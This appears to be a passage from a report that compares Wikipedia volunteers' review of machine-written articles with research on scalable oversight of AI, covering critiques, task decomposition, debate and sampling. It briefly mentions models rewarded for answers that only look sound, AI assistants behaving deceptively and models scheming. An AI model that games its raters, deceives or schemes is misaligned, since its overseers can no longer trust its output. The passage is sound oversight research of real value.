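A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. The news site Next traced 251 of the sites on its list to 85 publishers, so one publisher may own several sites that repeat the same mistake. If two independent sites each have a 10% chance of getting a fact wrong, the chance that both are wrong is about 1%. If one program writes for both, that chance can be as high as 10%.

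The same sites could also help an article survive a deletion discussion, because three machine-written profiles of the engineer would look like the coverage that makes a subject notable. To rule this out, a reviewer has to look beyond the text for a named journalist, an editor who can be contacted, or the original document behind the story.

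## What Wikipedia's experience implies for scalable oversight

A reviewer who checks the machine-written page about the engineer's bridge does everything right and still accepts a false claim. AI companies face a similar problem when they train LLMs, because they rely partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. If raters can't tell a sound answer from one that only looks sound, training rewards the model for looking sound. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) addresses this part of scalable oversight.

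Scalable oversight also has to handle large volumes of output. Maja Trębacz of OpenAI, in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argues that people's ability to verify code must grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. Wikipedia's problem is mostly one of volume, since most adults can compare a sentence with the page it cites. Research has concentrated on output that is hard to check, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. This gap is part of why Wikipedia's records are useful.

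### Critiques

One proposal is to have an AI system point out possible errors and a person check them. This assumes that confirming an error is easier than finding one. Saunders and colleagues trained LLMs to criticise summaries of short texts, and people who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes reviewing one piece of code, but an LLM critic caught many more of the deliberately planted bugs than they did. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist than it did.

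*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which kind of AI help works best for paid online workers judging whether sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI checker had already rated all 1,918 sentences and was right about 87.7% of them, compared with 75.1% for the average person. But people did better than the checker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Nine groups saw different parts of the checker's work on these sentences, and a tenth group worked without it.

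The unaided group was right 69.3% of the time. People who saw the checker's search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, which was the only significant improvement. Those who also saw its reasoning and verdict did very well when the checker was right, but worse than the unaided group when it was wrong.

The researchers then let the checker decide the other 1,638 sentences, while several people who could see the quotations voted on the 280. The combined accuracy was 91.3%, though people had looked at only 15% of the sentences. By these figures, the checker got roughly 125 of the sentences that nobody looked at wrong, nearly three times as many as the voters did.

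Wikipedia's flagging tools resemble critiques, because they replace some of the work of finding errors with judging flags. The comparison supports showing a reviewer the relevant passage before any verdict. The volunteers' source checker gives a verdict with an explanation, which could mislead a hurried editor, though the type of explanation seems to matter. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found that explanations tied to extracts from the evidence did not make people rely too much on wrong advice. It also warns that selective quotation could be highly persuasive.

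The value of help also depends on the reviewer's experience. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A tool that helps a new patroller could therefore slow down or mislead an experienced one.

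OpenAI has used a critic on a much larger scale to review code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in a post with the same title as the talk, give a rule for deciding whether a flag is worth showing:

value = P(right) × saving − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

If each flag takes five minutes to check and false alarms do no other harm, flags that are right one time in eight are worth checking only if catching an error saves at least 40 minutes. If half the flags are right, catching an error needs to save only ten minutes. OpenAI accepted that its code reviewer would miss more bugs so that programmers would trust its comments. Programmers revised their code after 46% of its comments on wholly AI-generated changes and 53% of its comments on changes written by people, although a programmer may also act on a mistaken comment.

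*Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production. OpenAI's code reviewer is arguably such a case, since it checks every proposed code change inside the company. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

### Breaking a judgement into parts

Another proposal is to divide a difficult judgement into questions that a person can answer separately. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, 2018). In that scheme, people answer small subtasks, and an AI system learns to reproduce and extend the reasoning that connects them.

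Xu and colleagues tried a version of this with more than 420 participants and the model GPT-5-mini. The model split each question into an average of about nine subtasks, answered them all, and passed those it was unsure about to a person. It then combined the answers into a final one. The researchers tested this on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. In the table, the unaided answers are majority votes.

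| Type of question | Questions | Right without help | Right with subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| Reading a long text | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Varied reasoning problems | 46 | 13 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Spotting deception | 17 | 9 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 |

Overall, the method made people's answers worse, although the paper's introduction describes it as an improvement. Without the deception questions, the totals are almost equal, at 34 and 36 out of 105. The gains came from questions with separable parts, such as facts to look up, but the numbers are too small to estimate the usual size of these gains.

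In the deception questions, participants had to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously in a conversation. These questions failed because the model broke them into subtasks about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and included none about whether the assistant was being deceptive. People could have answered every subtask correctly without helping to settle the main question.

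Good subtasks may not be enough either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also got a list of smaller questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it and 75% for GPT-4 alone. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when they were wrong.

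Wikipedia's sentence-level citations are a form of decomposition that works only if someone opens the source. Checking a citation is much easier than the task the freelancers had. Someone who knows no surgery can often tell whether a given page contains a given claim, but may not know where to look for the answer to a surgical question. Wiki Education's staff needed only this simpler check to find the unsupported claims in students' articles.

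The deception result also suggests that sentence-by-sentence checking will miss important omissions. An article can have a good source for every sentence and still leave out the main criticism of its subject. A reviewer has to read the whole article and know something about the subject to notice this. Wikipedia has separate rules on neutrality and on combining sources partly because verifying each sentence does not show whether the article as a whole is balanced or combines its sources properly.

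### Debate

Debate gives two AI systems the job of finding weak points. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The proposal depends on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If that holds, the judge can reach the right answer without being able to work it out alone.

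Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgements about little-known developments in science and technology. Roughly half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. In the main test, each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When one model argued for a single answer, which was false half the time, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Debate improved people's judgement, but more than two in five still chose the false statement. The debate group had started below the 50% that guessing would achieve, so some of the rise may have come from people who lost confidence in a wrong belief and then guessed.

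An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debates about COVID-19 claims raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser did not help. But in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people who saw the AI checker's arguments for both verdicts did no better than people without help.

The choice of comparison explains part of the disagreement. People can easily do better than an adviser that is wrong half the time, but a real LLM may be right much more often. In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people discuss questions with an LLM that was right 75% of the time. Those who first read arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, and their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for those who hadn't read the arguments. But this was no better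 than if they had accepted all the model's answers.

Debate may also become less effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier tests of oversight in four games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but in all four games, oversight succeeded less often as the system got stronger.

Talk-page disputes resemble debate, but they need informed people on both sides. The deletion discussion about the chemical compound was useful because several editors could understand a 1958 paper. If only the article's defender had read it, whoever closed the discussion would have had little to weigh. AI debaters have an advantage over volunteers because they can supply both sides for any subject. However, an editor in a deletion discussion can open the source, or find a new one, instead of relying on what the two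 sides say about it.

Carro and colleagues also compared ways of combining several judges. When people voted independently after reading a debate, group accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, and weighting votes by confidence brought it to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Wikipedia, by contrast, tells editors to give more weight to arguments than to the number of people on each side. The experiment doesn't show that this is wrong, because its participants talked for only three to ten minutes, while editors usually have a week to look for sources. It does suggest recording each editor's view before discussion begins, since later participants may otherwise follow earlier ones.

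Replacing the human judge with a cheaper model would save time, but AI judges' results after debates were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A developer would need to test each AI judge separately.

### What a developer can do that Wikipedia cannot

Much of what Wikipedia's volunteers have learned about recognising chatbot prose is of little use to a company overseeing its own model, because the company can log everything the model writes and doesn't need to identify that text by its style. That knowledge is more useful to publishers, teachers and others who receive text from outside.

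Complete logs also make random sampling easy. If a share *p* of outputs is wrong and reviewers check *n* of them at random, the margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If 20% of outputs are wrong, a sample of 400 estimates the error rate to within about four percentage points, whether the model produced ten thousand outputs or ten million. At five minutes each, the checks take 33 hours. Correcting every error takes more time as the volume of output grows, but measuring the error rate takes hardly any more. Wikipedia's volunteers could sample too, but nobody did so for OKA's 4,800 English articles.

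A developer who finds errors in a sample of a model's answers can use them to retrain the model, which may prevent the same errors in millions of later answers. A volunteer who corrects a Wikipedia article doesn't change the chatbot that produced the error, so the next contributor may paste in the same mistake.

Sampling works badly for rare, serious errors. If one output in 100,000 is dangerous, a sample of 400 has about a 0.4% chance of including a dangerous one. Reviewers can direct more of their checks to places where errors are likely. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes an algorithm that learns which tasks most need human checks within a fixed budget. But some checks should stay random, because an AI system can be confidently wrong. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the system was confidently wrong about the 125 sentences that nobody looked at.

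Paying reviewers helps less than one might expect. Recchia and colleagues paid their freelancers $17.50 per question and offered the second wave another $15 for most correct answers. That wave was still right only 74 to 75% of the time, no more often than GPT-4. Payment does get reviewers to show up, and an employer can assign the long, tedious items that volunteers leave in the queue.

Paid reviewers can still fall behind. *Queue & AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a backlog makes each minute of a reviewer's time more valuable, so that reviewers check only the drafts that look riskiest. In one example with illustrative numbers, the threshold for checking rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%, just as risky drafts become more common, so a draft with a 20% chance of error would no longer be checked. The mechanism would apply to a company as much as to Wikipedia.

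Developers can also question the model directly, while a Wikipedian usually has to ask the contributor. Questioning the model helped some participants in Recchia and colleagues' conversation experiment. In 72 cases, participants answered correctly even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of those cases, they had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. But a model that is consistently wrong won't contradict itself, and on average participants still did worse than the model alone.

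Wikipedia can refuse machine-written text because people can write articles without it. Open-source software projects, which also depend on volunteer reviewers, could do the same but seldom do. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a survey of 1,000 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, of which 118 had rules on AI. Of those rules, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. An AI company can't ban its own product's output, but it can restrict what the model does or delay its release. Song and colleagues describe a similar middle course at Korean Wikipedia, where editors stopped trying to absorb the extra work WikiVault created and slowed its production.

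### Work without a public source

Wikipedia's reviewers can check a claim against a published source. Many people overseeing AI lack this advantage because they review work such as business plans or new scientific results, whose conclusions no published source states yet.

Code has no such source either, but a reviewer can run it. Trębacz and colleagues found that an AI reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could run the code and see the rest of the program. Running code shows only what it does in the cases someone thought to test, so it doesn't guarantee that the code is correct, but it gives much stronger evidence than a fluent explanation does.

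Expert time is the main limit on checking new research. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye et al., 2026) describes a system in which one part looks for errors at different levels of detail and another decides whether each is substantial, minor or imaginary. The system is designed to reject as many invalid results as possible while rarely rejecting a valid one, so that experts read fewer bad candidates. It found errors in published papers that their authors confirmed, and it helped resolve three open conjectures in the Langlands programme, a branch of mathematics. But experts still had to confirm the results.

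Plans and broad research judgements are harder because their parts may also be matters of opinion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether another is scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). Experts may disagree even after reading everything. Dividing up the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but the paper leaves open how often that is true.

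One Wikipedia practice that should carry over is making the producer supply evidence that a reviewer can check quickly. Wiki Education asks students to quote the passage behind a claim, and Jain and colleagues' most useful assistant showed quotations that software had matched to real web pages. Reviewers could similarly require a model that proposes a plan to give the source of each figure it relies on. They would still have to judge whether the plan follows from the figures, but would spend less time checking whether the figures were real.

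Wikipedia's experience also supports limiting a model's output to what reviewers can handle, since their queues fill up even when each text is easy to check. A developer can set this limit before releasing the model, which Wikipedia could not do for ChatGPT.

Developers should also test whether a checking tool improves people's decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Geiger and Halfaker could measure what ClueBot NG contributed only because it broke down by chance. A developer can deliberately switch a tool off for a random share of outputs and compare the errors that get through with and without it.

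Finally, reviewers need time to become good at the work. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the full set of sentences rose by 7.6 points between the first and last waves, while the best assistant added four points on the hard sentences. These gains aren't directly comparable because the sets differ, and practice may not explain the whole rise because weaker raters may have dropped out. But the rise is still a reason for developers to keep experienced reviewers instead of recruiting new ones for each task.
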